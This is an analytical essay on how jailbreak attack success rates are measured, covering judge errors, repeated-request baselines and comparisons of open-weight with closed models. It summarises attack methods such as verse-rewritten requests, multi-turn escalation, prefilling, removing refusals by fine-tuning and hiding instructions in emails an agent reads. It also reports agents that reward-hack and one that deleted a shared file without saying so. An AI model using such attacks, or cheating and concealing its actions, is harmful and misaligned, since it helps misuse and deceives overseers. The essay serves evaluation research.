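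The choice of attack can change the ranking of targets in the same way. *Fair ASR* reports an ASR of 54.5% for GPT-4o and 96.0% for Llama 3.1 8B under best-of-N with up to 100 calls. Under CipherChat, a set of five fixed templates that encode the request, GPT-4o had the higher ASR, at 96.0% compared with 84.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition helps this much, a new jailbreak should have to beat repeated plain requests. Many studies instead compare the best of many jailbreak attempts with a single plain request. A 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues did this, with roughly 50 attempts for each jailbreak. On Llama 2 7B, the single plain request had a success rate of 31%, and the best jailbreak reached 88%.

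Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the same 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. The ASR was 83%. Most of the 17 jailbreaks had a lower ASR on that model, many below 60%.

The 83% probably overstates the rate of harmful answers. Many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, as the same paper points out, and a temperature of 2.0 is far above normal settings. The judge was a small classifier from Huang and colleagues' work. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also tried that classifier in its repeated-request experiment, which collected 100 answers per request from Llama 2 7B at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The classifier gave an ASR of 80%, nearly twice the researchers' informal estimate of 42%.

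Even 42% is a high rate for a model that refused all these requests when asked once, so the basic argument still holds with a stricter judge and a normal temperature. An attack that gets five answers per request needs a baseline in which the tester sends the plain request five times.

### Requests that are not harmful

A list of test requests can make a helpful model look unsafe if it treats harmless requests as forbidden. Chu and colleagues drew up 160 requests from AI companies' usage policies, ten in each of 16 categories. Some categories had attack success rates of 80% to 94% without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the supposedly forbidden questions asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

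They then went through the ten requests on political activities, a category in which Chu and colleagues had reported ASRs above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged that complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy at the time for one request, would have been borderline for seven and would not have violated it for two. A recurring problem was wording such as "Can you generate…", which asks whether the model is able to do something. Llama 3 sometimes replied that it could help and asked for details, without producing anything the policy banned. The audit covers only one category and reflects a few people's judgement, but they explain each verdict so that readers can assess the reasoning.

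Harmless requests on a list also distort comparisons between models. Suppose that 30 of 100 requests are harmless and that two models each comply with five of the 70 harmful ones. The first model also answers all 30 harmless requests, and the second refuses 20 of them. Their ASRs are 35% and 15%. The second model looks much safer only because it refuses more harmless requests.

ASRs for different subjects are also hard to compare. A model may have a higher ASR for adult content than for crime because the adult-content requests are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests come from real traffic, because it then shows how often each kind of harm occurs in use.

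### How judge errors change an ASR

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it wrongly counts as harmful. With one answer per request, a proportion $\alpha$ of the answers is harmful and the judge catches a share TPR of them. It also wrongly adds a share FPR of the remaining $1-\alpha$. The expected ASR is therefore

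$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two models both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

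The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. A larger sample would only make the false difference look more certain, and reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each model would not reveal the problem.

If the two error rates are the same for both targets, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}_A)-\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}_B) = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$$

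If the judge's error rates are the same for both targets, the errors shrink the measured gap between them but can't reverse it, provided that the judge does better than chance. The gap can shrink by more than half. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the group of judge models misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates held for every service, one that never gave a harmful answer would score about 38%, and one that gave harmful answers 20% of the time would score about 47%. The benchmark grades each system against a fixed reference to cancel some of this error, but its developers warn that the errors may not cancel evenly.

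False positives accumulate over repeated attempts at a request, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will report a success on 39.5% of requests after 50 answers and on 98% after 392, even if every answer is harmless. A high ASR from the best of hundreds of answers may therefore be due to judge errors rather than harmful answers.

Real judges don't err independently, but false successes may still accumulate over repeated attempts. *Escaping Alignment* examined its main judge's verdicts on answers from Qwen2.5-3B. On the 20 hardest requests, almost all the reported jailbreaks were false, and these false reports made up about 1.4% of answers. Over 300 attempts, that rate would produce at least one false success on about 98% of such requests, so even the requests that the model handled best would appear jailbroken.

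### How reliable current judges are

Methods of judging differ widely in their error rates. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* compared two judges, GPT-4 and a search for refusal phrases, with the majority view of three experts on 100 answers. Both judges missed 13.2% of harmful answers, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless ones and the phrase search wrongly flagged 53.2%. If the true success rate were 10%, the measured rate would be about 13% with GPT-4 and about 57% with the phrase search.

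Success rates are especially hard to compare when an attack produces odd answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had an average ASR of 96.0% when the judge searched for refusal phrases and 2.7% when Qwen3 assessed the content. The attack ranked best of eight by the first method and worst by the second. In 31 of its 50 final answers, Vicuna had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

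ASRs still depend on the choice of judge when language models replace phrase searches. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent judges differed by about 30% in the ASRs they gave DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested wrappers, which change how an answer is presented without changing its harmful content. The wrappers caused every general-purpose language model used as a judge to misjudge answers, but a classifier trained for the task was robust to them.

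The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open-weight models gave under five attacks. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers, four published judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. For plain requests, one judge's accuracy was 45% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on those from Gemma 27B. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

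The near-chance accuracy was measured only on labelled answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which judges handle easily, so accuracy over all answers would be much higher. The finding is still relevant to best-of-N tests, where one wrongly flagged answer is enough to count a request as a success. Using several judges may not help, because the four sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong label.

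Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%.

### Correcting for the judge

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the equation for the expected ASR can be solved for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

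*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction. It estimates the judge's error rates from a sample of human-labelled answers and reports a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in those estimates. In the example above, the corrected success rate is $(0.46-0.16)/0.60 = 50\%$ for model A and $(0.60-0.30)/0.60 = 50\%$ for model B.

The correction works badly with a weak judge because it divides by the difference between the judge's TPR and FPR, and a small difference magnifies every error. On a balanced sample, a judge that is right 55% of the time has a TPR only 0.10 above its FPR, so a one-point error in the measured ASR becomes a ten-point error in the corrected ASR. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. It also points out that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that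 those rates are the same for all of them. That assumption is in doubt when an open-weight model is compared with a closed one.

The TPR may also be impossible to estimate on a robust target, because the estimate requires harmful answers and the target may give none. This happened when FAR.AI checked its leaderboard's judge on Claude and GPT models.

### A local model against a filtered service

Chouldechova and colleagues leave out attacks that rely on access to the weights or on fine-tuning, which they say need a different set-up. In their notation, the attacker changes the prompt or the settings while the target $L$ stays the same. GCG still fits because it uses the weights to find its strings but delivers them as ordinary prompts. An attacker who retrains a downloaded model, however, replaces $L$ itself. The framework can cover this case if the conditions $\mathcal{C}$ state what the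 attacker may do to the target before sending requests, but Chouldechova and colleagues do not propose this extension.

A comparison between a downloaded model and a filtered service can then use either equal or realistic conditions.

| | Equal conditions | Realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and success criteria | Same for both | Same for both |
| Judge | Checked separately on each target's answers | Checked separately on each target's answers |
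| Attacks | Same prompts, using only features that both targets offer | The best available for each target |
| Attempts | Same number of calls | As many as the attacker's money, time and accounts allow |
| Filters | Same on both, or off on both | On for the service, removed from the local model |
| Changes to the weights | None | Allowed on the local model |
| Question answered | Which target resists the same attack better? | From which target can a given attacker get more harmful help? |

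Suppose both models comply with 1% of attempts at every request, and the service suspends an account after 20 attempts. With 20 attempts on each model, both ASRs are about 18%, and the tester correctly concludes that the models refuse equally well. An attacker can keep trying on the local copy, where the ASR reaches 98% after 392 attempts. The ASR on the service stays at 18% unless the attacker opens more accounts. Five accounts would allow 100 attempts and raise it to 63%.

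Equal conditions are hard to arrange because outsiders usually can't switch off a closed service's filters. They can put a filter in front of the local model, but not the provider's own. *Fair ASR* matches targets by the number of calls because testers can count calls on any service but can't measure the computation a closed model uses. It also argues that calls are scarce for an attacker because of rate limits, abuse detection and suspensions. That holds for commercial services but not for a local copy, so the same number of calls doesn't constrain an attacker equally on both.

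Counting calls is even less suitable when the attacker retrains the model. An attacker may spend $200 on removing a model's refusals and then succeed on the first call every time. The preparation costs $200 per answer for someone with one request and $2 per answer for someone with 100, so a report should state the preparation cost separately.

Attack success rates can still be compared when realistic conditions allow different methods for each target, as long as the rate is defined the same way for all of them. For example, it could be the share of a fixed set of requests for which a person with $500, one week and a stated level of skill gets an answer that meets the criteria. The result depends on the budget, time and skill chosen, so it helps to repeat the calculation for a novice and an expert.

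A measured ASR tends to understate what the best attacker could achieve, probably more so for a closed service, where testers have fewer attempts and less information. If a closed service has a lower measured ASR than an open-weight model, part of the difference may therefore reflect a less thorough search.

The most misleading design uses realistic conditions to answer a question that requires equal ones. For example, a tester might prefill answers on a local model, send only plain prompts to a service, and conclude that the service's developer trained better refusals.

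### Recommendations and their cost

Chouldechova and colleagues' NeurIPS position paper ends with four recommendations. Testers should define precisely what they are measuring, and compare only quantities that would support the intended conclusion. They should check that complying with each request would meet the success criteria. They should also report the judge's performance separately for each target and attack, and apply a statistical correction where the error rates differ.

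The recommendations apply only to tests meant as measurements. Red-teamers who want to show that a flaw exists need one convincing example and don't have to report an attack success rate.

A later paper, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, adds to this advice that the final answers should, where possible, be judged by a different model from the one that guided the attack, since a search can become tuned to its judge's scoring. The paper didn't fully meet that standard itself, because it used Qwen3 both to help with two of the attacks and to judge the results. An earlier critique, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), found similar problems throughout the testing process but also presented the opposing view that existing limitations have practical reasons.

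One such reason is the number of human labels required. To estimate a TPR of about 80% to within ten points, a tester needs roughly 60 labelled harmful answers, and a similar number of harmless ones for the FPR. Repeating this for each combination of four targets and five attacks takes about 2,400 labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected almost three times as many for a study of that size, so the work is feasible, but few papers do it.

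A tester who can't do this can still draw some conclusions when the gap between scores is large. Suppose two targets score 90% and 5% with one answer per request, and the tester is confident that on both targets the judge flags at most 10% of harmless answers and catches at least 70% of harmful ones. The first target's true rate is then at least $(0.90-0.10)/0.90$, or about 89%, and the second's is at most $0.05/0.70$, or about 7%, so judge error within those limits could not reverse the order. If the scores were 60% and 46%, the same limits would leave the order undecided.

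## Whether open-weight models are easier to jailbreak

People often describe open-weight models as more vulnerable than closed ones, as in the October 2026 CBS News headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The difference depends on the kind of attack. Open-weight models' safeguards clearly offer less protection against an attacker who controls the weights. These models have also resisted jailbreak prompts less well on average, but the developer matters much more than whether the weights are public. Open-weight and closed models differ little, on average, in how often they refuse plainly harmful requests sent without a jailbreak prompt.

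### Refusing a direct request

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine developers in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They sent each model 1,200 harmful requests from the industry group MLCommons, once in ordinary prose and once rewritten as verse, through standard APIs with the providers' default safety settings. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and five people labelled 600 of the roughly 60,000 answers as a check.

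Based on averages of the paper's figures for individual models, the 12 open-weight models gave unsafe answers to 9.6% of the prose requests and the 13 closed models to 6.7%. Part of this gap comes from Mistral, whose two open-weight models and one closed model all had rates above 20%. Without Mistral, the averages are 7.3% and 5.3%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had a rate of 0.8%, tied with the closed GPT-5 nano for the lowest. A developer can therefore train an open-weight model to refuse direct requests as reliably as the best closed models.

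Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, also used direct requests, without jailbreaks, in a 2026 pilot test. It asked one question per conversation and graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open-weight and four closed models. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher.

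The pilot included only four closed models, too few to give a reliable average difference between the two kinds of model. Two of the 23 open-weight models were also versions that other people had modified to remove refusals. If those two complied with nearly every request and the other 21 complied with 30%, including the two would raise the open-weight average to about 36%.

Two tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, seem to contradict each other. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. But The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

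The wording of the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks without an openly malicious purpose, and the model never refused during up to 300 turns. On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. Open-weight models may therefore differ most from closed ones on dual-use work, where refusals can also block legitimate users, such as security professionals who write exploits. A service that refuses every exploit-writing task is stricter but not necessarily better.

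Filters make the comparison harder to interpret. CAISI ran the open-weight models on its own servers without filters, and the US models with the safeguards the public gets, including specialised classifiers. The results show what a user of each would encounter, but not how much of the US models' advantage comes from trained refusals.

Open-weight models also differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the evaluation company Arena tested 15 of them as agents in December 2026. It selected 735 harmful requests about cyberattacks, fraud and privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Arena gave each model each request five times in an offline environment, and other models judged whether it had helped. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small (from the US company Thinking Machines), 8.4%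 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. A MiniMax model had done well in the terrorism pilot, so a developer's result on one test may not carry over to another model or task.

Arena found that agents complied in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, compared with 2.1% of runs that began with a written reply. The first step may reflect a decision the model has already made, so forcing agents to write something first might not reduce compliance. In 29.5% of cases, the model took some action before refusing. A judge that read only the final message would miss those actions. Arena has not yet tested closed models by the same method.

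### Resisting a jailbreak

Bisconti and colleagues tested a simple jailbreak in which DeepSeek-R1 rewrote all 1,200 requests as verse under fixed instructions. They did not adapt the verses to individual target models. The average success rate rose to 54% for the open-weight models and 33% for the closed ones. On a separate set of 20 handwritten poems, the averages were 76% and 49%.

Bisconti and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that the averages show no systematic advantage for closed models. Their other conclusion, that the developer matters more than whether a model is open-weight or closed, is much better supported. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 95% of the variation in their success rates on the 1,200 verse requests, while grouping them by access accounts for about 15%. Nine random groups would account for about a third of the variation, so the effect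 of the developer is still very large.

The closed models' advantage comes mostly from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Without them, the averages are 62% for open-weight models and 57% for closed ones. The study covers so few developers that the original gap depends heavily on which ones the researchers included.

Three developers had models of both kinds in the test.

| Developer | Open-weight models, success rate in verse | Closed models, success rate in verse |
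|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b 8.9%, gpt-oss-20b 23.3% | GPT-5 6.1%, GPT-5 mini 3.7%, GPT-5 nano 1.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B 69.1% | Qwen3-Max 55.4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 69.4%, Mistral Small 65.5% | Magistral Medium 77.2% |

At OpenAI and Alibaba, closed models resisted jailbreak prompts written in verse better than the company's open-weight models did, but at Mistral they did worse. The models in these comparisons also differ in ways other than access, such as size, with Qwen3-Max much larger than Qwen3-32B. Both gpt-oss models resisted verse prompts better than every closed model from Google, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral, which would be hard to explain if public weights were the main cause of weakness.

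Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how it responds to a particular prompt. If OpenAI released the weights of GPT-5, a jailbreak poem would be just as likely to work on a downloaded copy as on the hosted model, apart from the effect of any filters. Publication can still help attackers search for better prompts, but a test that sends the same prepared poems to every model doesn't measure that advantage.

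In two studies by the technology company Cisco, attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. In 2025, Cisco attacked eight open-weight models without using their weights. Attacks spread over several turns had the lowest success rate against Google's Gemma 3 1B, at 25.86%, and the highest against Mistral Large 2, at 92.78%. The multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-prompt rates.

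*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco tested each model with 2,006 single prompts and ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona, split a task into parts or escalate gradually. The success rate of these attacks ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off.

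Ten of the 15 closed models had lower multi-turn attack success rates than the best of the eight open-weight models, and the median closed model's rate was 16.2%. This favours closed models, but a single study of both kinds would be stronger evidence. Cisco ran the two studies at different times and chose the 2026 prompts partly for their high success rates, so the prompts could explain some of the gap. The 2026 report also reuses success labels from Cisco's testing system without giving the labels' error rates.

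Even among closed models, the ranking depends on whether attacks use single prompts or conversations. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time with single prompts and 73.35% with conversations. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate fell from 64.91% with single prompts to 30.85% with conversations.

Switching on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. That drop is about twice the average gap between open-weight and closed models in the verse study. Results for other models are mixed on whether reasoning helps, so this one may not apply beyond Grok. It does show that changing one setting on a single target could change the result of a comparison.

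CAISI also tested public jailbreaks, choosing the most effective of 30 for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most malicious cyber requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, failed almost completely when Struppek and colleagues attacked it through its API. Public weights alone therefore don't determine how well a model resists known jailbreak prompts.

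CAISI found a clearer advantage for closed models when it adapted its attacks to each target. It tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for attacks specific to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed US models. The adaptive test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions, so it's a narrow basis for a general ranking.

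Gray Swan's more recent *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes jailbreak tests for chemical and biological weapons on 54 models. A single attempt has a 1.4% chance of success in chemistry and 2.9% in biology against the closed GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon, which is also closed. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest in November 2026, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from NVIDIA's family of open-weight models. These extremes fit the general pattern, but they are weak evidence about the averages for open-weight and closed models.

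Some closed services are also weak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reported that its attacks succeeded against two of the four closed services it tested. The evidence supports the claim that open-weight models have resisted jailbreak prompts less well on average than closed ones. It doesn't show that a particular open-weight model is weaker than a particular closed one, or that releasing a model's weights caused its weakness.

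### Age, capability and filters

Open-weight and closed models in the same study often differ in age. Mistral Large 2, which had the highest multi-turn attack success rate in Cisco's 2025 test, came out in July 2024. Among the closed models tested in 2026, Amazon's Nova Lite had a rate of 28.87% and its successor, Nova 2 Lite, had 7.89%. If successive open-weight models improve as much, a study that includes many older ones will make open-weight models as a group look worse.

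Matching release dates leaves a difference in capability, because leading open-weight models trail closed ones by several months on AISI's cyber tests.

Lower capability can make a model look safer or less safe. Cisco attributes the relatively low attack success rate against Gemma partly to Google's attention to safety. But the version it tested has only 1 billion parameters, and a model that small may be unable to follow a long conversation or produce usable harmful content. Bisconti and colleagues similarly suggest that small models may resist attacks written in verse because they don't understand the hidden request.

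However, their results don't give a simple correction for size. Smaller GPT-5 models resisted verse better, but gpt-oss-20b did worse than gpt-oss-120b. Llama 4 Scout also did slightly worse than the larger Maverick, at 49.6% against 43.4%.

Filters affect the newest large comparison, the Safety Index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis describes in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which uses common jailbreak techniques. It covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons and child abuse. The score is a weighted average of a model's refusal rate on harmful requests and its compliance rate on harmless ones. Refusals count for more, but a model can't get the best score by refusing everything.

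Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to imitate how a motivated person could use each model. Suppose two models each refuse 90% of harmful requests without a filter, and the closed service adds a filter that catches half of the rest. The index would show refusal rates of 90% for the open-weight model and 95% for the closed one, even though their developers had trained refusals equally well. These rates are useful to someone worried about misuse, but the difference between them is not evidence about training.

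### What the testers sell

Cisco sells AI security products and ran its 2025 test with one of them. The accompanying article recommends measures such as conversation-aware guardrails, live monitoring and regular red-teaming. The company has a commercial reason to present models as unsafe without added protection. It also has some reason to stress the risks of open-weight models in particular, because a business that runs one has to arrange its own filters.

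However, Cisco's report on closed models is almost as alarming as its article on open-weight ones. Cisco's commercial interest is therefore a better reason to question how high the success rates are than which models did best. Its explanation for the differences between open-weight models also deserves caution. Cisco infers from technical reports and test results that developers such as Meta and Alibaba concentrated on capability and left safety to their customers, but it didn't compare models that differed only in safety training.

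The companies supporting the Safety Index have different commercial interests. Artificial Analysis launched it with their support, alongside a classification of AI risks developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Some supporters, such as Cisco, CrowdStrike, HiddenLayer and Gray Swan, sell security products, while Reflection and Hugging Face benefit from wider use of open-weight models. These interests don't show that any result is wrong, but they make it more useful to publish the prompts, answers and judge error rates so that outsiders can check the scores.

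### Agents that cheat without being attacked

In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a news article about Gray Swan's tracker, Whitehead (2026) says that open models fared worst when leading models acted as autonomous agents. This is a separate claim from those about jailbreaks. The tracker's best-known agent test measures reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to satisfy a scoring system without doing the task properly.

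In this test, each agent works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. This wasn't a jailbreak, because nobody had tried to trick the agent into causing harm.

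Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, 62.8%, while the closed GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs. Open-weight agents could still do worse on average, but whether a model's weights are open doesn't determine the result here either. A model could cheat often on ordinary tasks and resist jailbreaks well, or the reverse. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests are a better measure of how easily an attacker can misuse a model.

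### Protection against someone who controls the weights

The claim that open-weight models offer less protection is strongest when the attacker runs the model. This attacker can leave out filters, write the start of an answer or change the weights, even if the model resists ordinary prompts well. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused almost every direct request but complied once the testers wrote the opening of its answer.

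The two models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot that had their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The pilot sent them ordinary questions, so a user needed no jailbreaking skill once somebody had altered the weights. CAISI left the trained refusals in place when it tested GLM-5.2, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The Safety Index also tests open-weight models with their trained refusals in place, although a motivated person running a model locally could remove them. Its scores therefore probably overstate how much protection an open-weight model offers against such a person. A fairer test of that threat would compare closed services under their normal restrictions with open-weight models that the testers had altered as effectively as they could. It would also need to check whether the altered models gave correct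 and useful answers.

Closed models partly share this weakness when a provider lets customers fine-tune them, but those customers have less control than someone with a downloaded copy. An attacker who stole a closed model's weights would have the same control as someone with a downloaded copy, but the attacks in these studies didn't involve theft.

The importance of control over the weights also depends on the expected attacker. A bank that runs an open-weight model for customer service keeps the weights on its own machines, and its customers can only send messages. The bank can add filters, limit the number of attempts and suspend accounts, much as a closed provider does. For the bank, the model's resistance to jailbreak prompts and the quality of these safeguards matter more than how easily a stranger could alter another copy. A government deciding how to respond to the release of a highly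 capable model is mainly concerned about such altered copies.
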